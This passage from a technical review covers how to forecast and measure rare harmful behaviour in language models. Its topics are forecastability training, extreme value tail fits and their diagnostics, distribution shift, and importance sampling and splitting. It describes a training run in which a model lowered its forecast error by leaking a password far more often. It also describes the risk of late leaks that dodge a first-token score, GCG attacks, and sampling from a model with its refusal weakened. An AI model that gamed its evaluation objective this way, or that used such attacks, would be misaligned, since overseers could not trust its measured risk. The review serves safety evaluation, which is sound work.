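If common queries carry no information about the rare ones, no forecasting method can succeed on common queries alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. For a given collection of queries, the shape of the tail depends on the model, so training can reshape it. Their method, forecastability training, repeats these steps:

1. Split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set.
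2. Fit the usual line to the highest evaluation scores and forecast the highest deployment scores.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared forecast errors, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behavior.

A model could satisfy this objective by leaking on every query, since its worst leak would then be easy to forecast. Something like this happened in an early version, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

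As a safeguard, the main version uses an "improving-only mask", which lets a query's training signal through only if following it would lower that query's risk score. A score can still rise, because all queries share the same model parameters. The mask alone was also not enough to improve the forecast. When training used the mask with a fixed split, leaks became much rarer, but the squared error rose to 6.4. Drawing a new split at every step prevents the model from adapting to one evaluation set.

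Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method in the password game, on passwords they had held out of training, and in a gridworld, where a simulated agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became.

| | Forecastability training | Direct training to lower risk | Calibration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
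| Password game | 60 | under 6 | under 6 |
| Gridworld | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| Gridworld, calibration added to both kinds of training | 52 | 26 | — |

In the gridworld, forecastability training by itself did no better than simply training the agent to perform well. The advantage appeared only after calibration.

The 60-fold figure is an average of the ratios from ten training runs. The mean squared error fell 44-fold, from 3.08 to 0.070. This means the forecast of the highest leak probability was typically off by a factor of about 57 before the training and about 1.8 after it. But the training also lowered that probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and direct training lowered it by about as much. At that level, nobody would see a leak from these queries, so the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters.

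Minimal-change training better tests whether forecasting can improve while there is still something to forecast. It penalizes any rise in a score above its original value, but lets a score that has fallen recover toward that value. A second constraint discourages squeezing all the high scores together, which would make them easier to forecast without straightening the tail.

On toxic WildChat prompts, this version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, or the error itself by a factor of about 1.8. It used 250 evaluation prompts and fitted the line to the top 50 scores. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts. In one set with a large initial error, the typical error fell from 1.5 to 0.64 orders of magnitude, so the forecast was still typically off by a factor of about four. The highest probability of an offensive first word fell about 50-fold on average, so even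 this version changed the risk considerably.

### What training against a risk score can hide

A model may lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could learn to reveal the password a few words later.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked for late leaks by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original, directly trained and forecastability-trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it first appeared after the first token. Neither trained version leaked it at all. This result rules out frequent late leaks on the sampled queries, but a sample of this size could easily miss a leak that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

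The first training runs on toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. In the models that Schwarzer and Niekum sampled, most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty for changing ordinary behavior applied to the first token that the model generated, which normally opens a reasoning section, whereas the risk score applied to the first token of replies with reasoning turned off. The penalty therefore kept the opening of the reasoning section largely intact but did not protect the replies. Direct training ruined replies in the same way. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these results as evidence for their method, although the average reduction in squared forecast error reached 326-fold for the 4-billion-parameter model.

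With minimal-change training, the penalty applied to the correct token, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. But every held-out set contained at least one prompt that became riskier, by a factor of about ten in the worst case.

The choice of token also affects how much forecastability training appears to change the model's ordinary output. In the password game, it changed the output about 150 times less than direct training did at the first generated token, but about half as much as direct training did at the token where the risk score applied.

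In the password game, training also made five other ways of extrapolating the scores more accurate, so the model had not merely adapted to one formula. But they all used the same risk score, and the held-out passwords came with the same kinds of queries as the training passwords. Training can correct for a kind of query missing from small tests only if that kind appears in the large query sets used for training, so a developer needs to have already found the dangerous kind before later forecasts from small tests can be reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the method to be most useful when developers need many such forecasts.

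### When deployment queries come from somewhere else

The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If they don't, the forecast error gains another term, the difference between the two distributions' one-in-n scores.

To test the effect, Schwarzer and Niekum evaluated the model on the mildest tricks in the password game and deployed it on the others. The mean squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training reduced the error about 59-fold on average, but the training used samples from the deployment distribution. The experiment did not include a shift the developer had not anticipated.

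Schwarzer and Niekum prove that developers cannot rule out a dangerous shift by checking that the two sets of queries are similar overall. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. However small this divergence is, the one-in-n scores can be arbitrarily far apart if n is large enough.

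The proof starts with exponential scores for the evaluation queries. For deployment, it replaces a fraction 2/n of them with scores that are higher by log n + D. With n = one million and D = 10, the KL divergence between the two score distributions is at most 0.00003, and a sample of 1,000 deployment queries would have only a 0.2% chance of including an altered score. Yet the one-in-a-million score is at least 10σ higher in deployment than in evaluation. In the worked forecast, a shift of that size would raise the one-in-a-million elicitation probability from 0.065 to about 0.6.

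Statisticians who study worst cases had met the same difficulty. According to *What's in a ball?* (2015), some distributions have alternatives within even a small KL divergence whose tails are so heavy that they have no finite average. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) recommends other measures of difference because allowing for every alternative within a given KL divergence can lead to very pessimistic estimates.

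One alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1 and so penalizes large ratios more heavily. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) calculates the heaviest tail this divergence allows. If the original probability of exceeding x falls like x⁻⁴, the worst case falls like x⁻², so the tail index ξ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The divergence therefore limits how heavy the tail can be, but the worst case is still much heavier than the original.

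It is more useful to assume that high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in evaluation. The one-in-n deployment score is then no higher than the one-in-ρn evaluation score, so the tester can forecast for ρn queries instead of n. In the worked example, setting ρ = 10 raises the forecast for a million queries from 0.065 to 0.16. The noise in the fitted line remains, and the tester has to justify the value of ρ.

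Evidence from OpenAI suggests that changes in the queries often matter less for common failures than one might fear. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* separates the effect of older conversations from that of an imperfect test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Much older conversations gave rougher predictions. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict failure rates in current models, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. The old conversations contain little such work.

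*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method loses resolution for very rare events. A query distribution could therefore pass this kind of check even if its one-in-a-million queries became far more dangerous.

### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adjust their queries to the model's responses. The password game shows how much an adaptive attacker can gain. In one scan, the mildest queries never reached a leak probability of 0.007, but the GCG queries exceeded 0.5 for 25 of the 40 passwords. Schwarzer and Niekum set GCG queries at 0.32% of the total, but an attacker with the program could send only GCG queries. That would make them about 310 times as common, so ρ would have to be at least 310. Raising ρ that far would help only if the evaluation set contained enough GCG queries to show how high their scores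 go.

Testers can run the attack program themselves, but Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can also be wrong. A search may find a failure that no user would trigger, or miss one because it tries the wrong kind of change to the query. Its results apply only to the model it was run on. The GCG queries in the password game targeted the model as it was before forecastability training, so the large fall in leak probability shows only that the old attacks stopped working. An attacker who searched again on the trained model might find new ones.

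## How can one check a tail fit before relying on it?

Schwarzer and Niekum could measure the errors of the Gumbel-tail forecasts because they also ran the deployment queries. A tester who has only the evaluation set must judge a fit by the data it was fitted to. In June 2026, Zhou showed how easily such a fit can mislead, even on a simpler question than forecasting. Zhou asked whether two language models can have tails of different shapes when they are equally toxic both on average and in their worst tenth of replies.

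Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, then gave each completion a probability of being toxic. Zhou set rules in advance for comparing the models' tail indices. A pair of models had to pass five checks:

1. Their average scores are practically equal. The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie within ±0.10.
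2. The averages of their worst tenth of scores are practically equal, with a tolerance of ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The Anderson–Darling test, a goodness-of-fit test that gives extra weight to the tails, does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level.
5. Moving the threshold up or down by two percentage points changes each estimate of ξ by less than 0.05.

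The tails of such a pair counted as different only if their ξ estimates differed by more than 0.10 and the 95% confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap.

The first two checks require evidence that the models are similar. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small sample often misses a difference that exists.

### Too few extremes

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the internal representation of the input in Qwen2.5-3B. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount. Both fits comfortably passed the Anderson–Darling test, but the pair failed the third check because each fit used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 excesses. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916.

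The standard error of the estimated ξ, about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses, would have revealed the same problem. The two pilot estimates have standard errors of 0.17 and 0.20. The variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the difference is 0.26, and the observed difference was only about 1.1 times that. The two confidence intervals also overlapped widely.

The same reasoning gives the sample size needed to detect a true difference Δ. If both models have k excesses and roughly the same ξ, the standard error of the difference is (1 + ξ)√(2/k). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

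Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84)(1 + ξ)√(2/k).

Solving for k gives

k ≥ 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

The table applies this formula at ξ = 0, with the threshold at the top 5% of scores.

| Difference in ξ | Excesses per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

Heavier tails need more data. Near ξ = 0.9, as in the pilot, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 5,700 excesses per model.

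These sizes are minimums, and Zhou's rule is stricter than the test they are based on. In simulations with 1,500 excesses per model, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. It detected a true difference of 0.10 in less than half of trials, because about half of the estimated differences then fall below the 0.10 that the rule requires. When there was no difference, it gave a false positive in at most 4% of trials.

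### What ten points can show

The Gumbel-tail method fits its line to ten scores and assumes that ξ is zero on the scale of the elicitation score ψ. With k = 10 and ξ = 0, the standard error of the estimated ξ is 0.32, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. Ten points are therefore too few to distinguish a Gumbel tail from a bounded or heavy one. Even this interval is optimistic, because the standard error formula holds only for large samples. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, recommend at least about 20 excesses for any fit and warn that small samples can give heavily biased estimates.

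Uncertainty in ξ can change a forecast greatly. In the earlier worked example, the elicitation probability was 10⁻⁶ at the one-in-100 level and 10⁻⁴ at the one-in-1,000 level, and the straight line gave 0.065 at the one-in-a-million level. A generalized Pareto curve through the same two points gives 0.002 if ξ is −0.3 and 0.97 if ξ is 0.3. Both values of ξ are within one standard error of zero.

### Scores with a ceiling

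Zhou first fitted the tails of the toxicity probabilities themselves. With the threshold at the top 5%, the four estimates of ξ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. That can't be the true limiting shape, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, moving the threshold to the top 1% changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01.

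The negative value comes from the ceiling. Of Mistral-Nemo's top 1% of scores, 14% were above 0.9, and Detoxify gave nearly the same score to a violent threat, a rant about football and a quoted argument. The high values more likely come from the probability scale. Zhou attributes them to the ceiling too, but a ceiling by itself lowers a tail index. Most of the scores were far below 1, with an average of about 0.003 for Qwen, and in that range a probability is almost exactly the exponential of its logit, log(s/(1 − s)). If the logits have an exponential tail with scale σ, the probabilities have a Pareto tail with ξ = σ until they approach the ceiling.

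Zhou therefore refitted the tails on the logit scale, which has no upper limit. At the top 1%, the estimates were −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179, and all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test.

Nonlinear changes of scale can have this effect even without a ceiling. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) analyzed North Sea wave heights in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*. The heights gave a tail index of −0.12, which implies a maximum height. Their squares, which are proportional to the force on an offshore platform, gave 0.11, which implies no maximum. Neither confidence interval included zero. The estimated hundred-year wave was 14.7 meters high using the heights and 16.3 meters using their squares.

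The choice of scale matters much more for the Gumbel-tail method, which extrapolates further. Like ψ, the logit of an elicitation probability has no upper limit, so a tester could reasonably fit the line to either. For the two levels in the worked example, a straight line in the logit puts the one-in-a-million elicitation probability at 0.99, while a line in ψ puts it at 0.065. Halfway between the two observed levels, the lines give 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, too close for ten scores to distinguish. Zhou claims only that the logit made the fit acceptable here, not that it is the best scale. A tester with no strong reason to prefer one scale should make the forecast on several.

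Changing the scale does not fix every poor fit. Zhou also scored the completions by how improbable their words were according to Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models tested. This score has no upper limit, but the Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for every model at every threshold tried. The highest-scoring completions included code, boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers, so the tail was a mixture of different kinds of text.

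### One threshold out of five

On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. One pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, appeared to have different tails at the top 3%, where the estimates differed by 0.139 and the confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair met the criteria at any other threshold, so testing only the top 3%, or reporting only the most striking of the five results, would have been misleading.

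The pair failed the fifth check. Zhou reports that Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 at both neighboring thresholds, but the published values show a change of only 0.012 for the top 1%, so the failure must come from the top 5%.

This case is less clear than the pilot. With 900 excesses per model, a difference of 0.139 is about three standard errors. At the top 1%, the estimates still differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10. There may be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

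Zhou's final conclusion that the tail index did not separate any pair is based on the top 1%. That leaves only 300 excesses per model, fewer than the 500 the third check requires. By the sample-size formula, the smallest difference one can reliably detect with 300 excesses is about 0.23. One also can't apply the fifth check as defined, because no threshold lies two percentage points above the top 1%.

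Some of the rules also seem to have changed during the work. The original plan was to use probabilities and the top 5%. Zhou acknowledges choosing the top 1% after seeing the results. The tolerances for the first two checks are stated in logits, a scale adopted only after the full-size fits on probabilities had failed.

The conclusion also depends on one pair, because the other five had averages too different to pass the first two checks. Doubling the tolerances lets in two more pairs, and neither shows a difference above 0.10. All the prompts come from one dataset, and Zhou has not yet shown that the protocol can confirm a real difference between language models. The study is good evidence that careless tail fits produce false findings, but weak evidence that these models have the same tail shape.

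### Threshold-stability plots

The fifth check is a simple version of a standard diagnostic, in which the tester fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over many thresholds and plots the estimates of the tail index ξ with their confidence intervals. If excesses over a threshold u follow this distribution with tail index ξ and scale σ, then excesses over any higher threshold v follow one with the same ξ and the scale σ + ξ(v − u). *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends choosing the lowest threshold above which the estimates of ξ are roughly constant, allowing for their uncertainty.

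A flat stretch is weaker evidence than it looks, because fits at neighboring thresholds share most of their data and tend to agree even when both are wrong. At high thresholds, the intervals become so wide that almost any pattern is compatible with a constant ξ. The plot also doesn't show whether the distribution fits at all. After reviewing more than 40 ways to choose a threshold, Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no correct threshold, because most distributions approach their limiting shape gradually.

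Plotting the extrapolated level against the threshold is therefore also useful. Belzile and Davison used 14 methods to choose a threshold for 139 summers of rainfall in Padua. The thresholds left between 34 and 663 excesses, and the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the hundred-year level stayed between 108 and 125 mm. A hundred years is shorter than the record, so this agreement doesn't show that longer extrapolations would be as stable.

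### Quantile plots and confidence intervals

A quantile plot compares the sorted excesses with the values the fitted distribution predicts. If the fit is good, the points lie near the diagonal. The highest points matter most for extrapolation but vary most by chance. For 100 excesses from an exponential tail, the largest falls between 3.3 and 8.3 scale units in 95% of samples. To show how much scatter to expect, the tester can simulate many samples from the fitted distribution, refit the distribution to each, and draw a band around the diagonal.

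The plot reveals large errors, such as scores clustering at a ceiling, but it can't confirm the tail index, just as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not confirm CLEVER's endpoints.

A forecast should also come with a confidence interval for the extrapolated level. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works badly because the data typically rule out low values much more firmly than high ones. A profile-likelihood interval allows for this asymmetry. For each candidate level, the tester finds the best-fitting distribution that has that level, and keeps the candidate if the fit is not much worse than the best overall.

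Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, analyzed daily rainfall at an airport on the Venezuelan coast, using 142 excesses from 1961 to November 1999. They estimated that the wettest day in 50 years has an even chance of exceeding 148 mm, with an interval for that level from 109 to 247 mm. The interval extends 99 mm above the estimate but only 39 mm below it. Their simulations also show that with 20 to 50 excesses, maximum likelihood tends to underestimate ξ, and therefore the extremes far into the tail.

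### Holding out the largest observations

The most direct check is to forecast extremes that are already in the data. One can split the data at random, fit the tail on a small part, and compare the forecast with the extremes in the large held-out part, as in the experiments at Anthropic. Deleting the highest scores and fitting the rest would mislead, because the deletion creates an artificial ceiling.

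One held-out set can test forecasts for many deployment sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum use the fact that the j-th highest of N scores lies near the level that one query in N/j exceeds. With 90,000 held-out queries, the highest score tests the forecast for 90,000 queries, the tenth highest the forecast for 9,000, and the thirtieth highest the forecast for 3,000. Errors that grow steadily toward the highest ranks suggest that the tail bends away from the fitted curve.

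The comparison should focus on these ranks. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that two predictions can have similar average accuracy scores while their tails differ. Repeating the random split shows how much the forecast depends on which queries are in the small part. It adds little information about the extremes, because the same few top queries are in almost every large part.

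### A change beyond the data

All these checks use the sample, so they cannot detect a change in the tail that does not affect the sample. Suppose two distributions differ only in the highest millionth of their probability. A sample of 30,000 has a 97% chance of containing no value from that part, so any test's probability of raising an alarm can differ by at most three percentage points between the two distributions. A held-out set has the same limit at its own size, and no check can detect the effect of a kind of query that is missing from all the data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) makes the general point that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee needs additional assumptions.

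A wrong assumption about the tail can have serious consequences, as the Venezuelan airport example shows. Before December 1999, standard diagnostics showed no problem with fitting a Gumbel distribution to the annual rainfall maxima. Then 410 mm of rain fell in one day, almost three times the previous maximum in about 40 years of records. The floods and landslides killed around 30,000 people.

Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, used two thresholds to fit generalized Pareto distributions to the earlier data for December to April. Both quantile plots looked acceptable. With the threshold at the top 3% of days, the estimate of ξ was 0.27, and a day like the one in 1999 would be expected about once in 600 years. With the threshold at the top 1%, the estimate was −0.03, and such a day would be expected once in 30 million years. Each estimate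 had a standard error of 0.14.

The estimates in the threshold-stability plot changed markedly between thresholds, which was a sign of trouble, but the plot could not show which fit to trust. The higher threshold, which theory normally favors, gave the worse answer. Süveges and Davison suspect that the record mixed two kinds of rain, a common kind with a light tail and a rarer kind that occasionally produces enormous totals. They recommend combining the statistics with atmospheric physics, which could identify the rarer kind before it causes a disaster.

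## How does extrapolation compare with sampling the rare event directly?

No check on a sample can detect a change in the tail beyond the sampled values, so observing rare failures directly is safer than extrapolating to them. But plain random sampling usually takes too much computation. Estimating a probability p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p samples, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can need far fewer because they deliberately make failures more frequent, then correct the estimate to account for this.

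### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution q in which failures are common, and weights each failure to undo the alteration. Let p(x) be the original probability of an outcome x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

P(failure) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The last sum is the average of h(x)p(x)/q(x) under q, so a tester can estimate it by sampling from q. The identity holds as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

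Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and an altered copy of it does so with probability 0.5. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times as probable under the copy, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. If 48 of 100 answers from the copy are harmful, the estimate is 48 × 0.0002/100, or 0.000096. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about a million answers to be as precise.

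Real weights are rarely so even. Suppose half of the original model's harmful probability comes from a second kind of answer, which the copy gives only once in 10,000 tries. About 99% of samples of 100 will contain no such answer, and their estimates will be about half the true value. In the other 1%, a single answer with a weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is correct, but a tester who draws only one sample of 100 will probably get an estimate that is too low.

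### Rare tokens in small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared importance sampling with a form of extrapolation. Both methods estimated the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They tested three small models on eight kinds of input, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal digits. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find such tokens.

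One version of importance sampling chose each input token independently, favoring tokens that seemed likely to raise the target's score. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk toward inputs with high scores, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

The extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to the network's internal values and calculated the target's probability from it. The simpler method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other split each internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning n observations into n² artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

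Both versions of importance sampling had a lower average error than the recombination method, and the normal curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. These results don't show how importance sampling compares with extreme value theory, because none of the methods fitted a tail to the highest scores.

The scoring also hid a weakness of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not know those probabilities. On the same benchmark without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros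 but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The reference values for those tokens are also rough, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

ARC concedes that single tokens are an unrealistic kind of failure, because a developer could filter out a dangerous one. Its researchers are still more interested in methods that can estimate a failure's probability without finding an example. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that output, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

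*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for simple networks with random weights. Its method approximates the distributions of the internal values layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. The method outperformed sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases, and its advantage in estimating tail probabilities grew as the events became rarer. Trained language models and their inputs are much less regular.

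### Harmful answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers, drawing them from a version of the target model with its tendency to refuse partly removed. They weaken this tendency by subtracting part of the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as it generates an answer. Subtracting more makes harmful answers more common but less like those of the original model, so the importance weights become more uneven. To limit this, they mix in the original model's token probabilities and can switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

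This let them estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Their evidence is weaker for much smaller probabilities. They computed the reference values from 10,000 answers per request and left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful, which excludes 99% of requests with a true probability of one in a million. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 has therefore not been checked directly.

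Sampling supported the higher estimates. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 requests. The original wording produced a harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the rewording with the highest estimated risk did so for 61%.

The method needs access to the model's weights and an automatic judge to label the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, neither plain nor importance sampling can measure a true failure rate of one in a million.

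### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, a random guess at a 12-digit code is right with probability 10⁻¹². If a device shows how many leading digits are correct, one can keep the guesses with a correct first digit, copy them, redraw their other digits, and repeat this for each later digit. Each of the 12 steps succeeds with probability 0.1, so the probability of guessing the whole code is 0.1¹² = 10⁻¹².

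For a network, let s(x) be a score that reaches zero when the input x causes a failure, and choose rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K = 0. Then

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied this to classifiers, defining s as the highest score among the other classes minus the predicted class's score.

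1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy through up to 1,000 small random changes, rejecting any that take it below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the inputs distributed as random inputs above that level would be.
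5. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions.

If the moves made the inputs fully independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a standard error of 3%, and the product of all twelve would have a standard error of about 10%. With 1,000 changes per copy, the estimate takes about 110 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁴ runs for the same precision.

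Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 conditions. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed 8 with ten billion inputs per condition. A splitting run typically took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. The two methods also agreed on a much larger image classifier wherever failures were common enough for both methods to detect.

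Splitting estimates the proportion of perturbations that cause an error, whereas the CLEVER score estimates the size of the smallest such perturbation. This form of splitting uses no gradients, so it would still work if a staircase function made every gradient zero, provided that the random changes can cross the steps. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny proportion does not guarantee safety against an attacker. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly gives such a guarantee for some small networks.

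Splitting also needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to failure. If the device in the example reported only whether the whole code was correct, there would be no intermediate levels, and the tester would again have to reach an event of probability 10⁻¹² in a single step. An extreme value fit has the same weakness, because the scores of ordinary inputs would carry no information about the rare input.

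### Splitting language-model outputs and prompts

Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so Parulekar and Liu's splitting method changes the network's internal activations instead. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, its estimates had less overall bias than those of the recombination method but varied more from token to token. Splitting usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, while recombination did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates to the distribution they fitted to the activations, which did not match the real one far into the tail.

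*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) splits answers while the model is writing them. The method keeps a fixed number of partial answers, each with a weight, and regularly groups them by how likely they seem to become harmful. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations. If a group has room for ten partial answers but contains only one, with a weight of 0.001, the program replaces it with ten copies that each have a weight of 0.0001. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

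This estimate is provably unbiased for any way of grouping, although a poor grouping makes it noisier. Because all the answers come from the original model, a tester can also reuse them after changing the definition of failure. A model altered to produce one kind of failure might rarely produce the new kind.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies splitting to prompts, using only the model's replies. The method makes small changes to a list of 200 random numbers, then uses a second model's numerical representations of tokens to convert the list into a 40-token prompt. The failures are extremely long or extremely repetitive replies.

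For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the intermediate levels were reply lengths of 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about a tenth of the prompts at each stage passed the level. About 23% of the final 1,000 prompts drew replies of at least 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long was 0.1³ × 0.23, or 0.00023. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found about one such reply.

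These numbers apply only to the artificial prompts. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.545 with prompts built from its own token representations and 0.009 with prompts built from those of a small Qwen model. The paper therefore presents the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same prompts, not as rates in real use. It claims accuracy only in the range where it compared the estimates with plain sampling.

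### More attempts or more queries

Extrapolating to more attempts at the same queries is a different problem from extrapolating to new queries. The Beta-Binomial method that Feng and colleagues proposed in January 2026 is for repeated attempts. It assumes that elicitation probabilities vary between queries according to a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The tester estimates α and β from the number of successes in a few attempts per query. With B as the beta function, the average probability that N attempts at a query all fail to produce the behavior is

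B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

which falls roughly like N^(−α) when N is large. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average elicitation probability is 0.01 and the formula becomes 99/(99 + N). After 1,000 attempts per query, about 9% of queries would still not have produced the behavior. If every query had a probability of exactly 0.01, that figure would be only 0.004%.

The exponent depends on the queries that are hardest to exploit, as in the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues. Because the worst-query risk depends on the easiest ones instead, an accurate forecast for more attempts is no evidence about new and more dangerous queries.

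Angell and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of a set of new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold. They use only the fraction of evaluation queries above that threshold, so if the threshold is higher than the largest observed value, the forecast is zero no matter how many new queries there are.

That matters even for small extrapolations. The deployment set held 70% of the queries, so a random split would put the riskiest query there 70% of the time, and its value would then lie in the range where the forecast is zero. The gap was probably small in this experiment because the two sets were so similar.

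With 1,000 evaluation queries and a million later ones, the riskiest query is almost certain to be among the later ones. The empirical forecast of the probability that at least one later query exceeds a given threshold drops from practically 100% just below the highest observed value to 0% just above it. An extreme value fit replaces this sudden drop with a gradual decline. Because there are no observations above the highest observed value, the forecast there depends heavily on the assumed shape of the fitted curve.

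### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | What the tester needs | When it can miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | About 100/p samples for a 10% error | The sample is too small to contain a failure |
| Importance sampling | An altered distribution, and the probability of each sample under both distributions | The altered distribution rarely produces an important kind of failure |
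| Multilevel splitting | A score that rises toward failure, and a way to vary inputs or continue partial answers | Failure has no intermediate stages, or the program loses the route to it |
| Extreme value fit | Scores for a random sample of queries | The tail changes shape beyond the sample |

Plain sampling is the best choice when failures are common enough to count, because it needs the fewest assumptions. For rarer failures on a fixed query, importance sampling works well if the tester can alter the model so that it produces the same failures more often. Splitting partial answers does not require an altered model, but the version that groups them by internal activations requires access to those activations.

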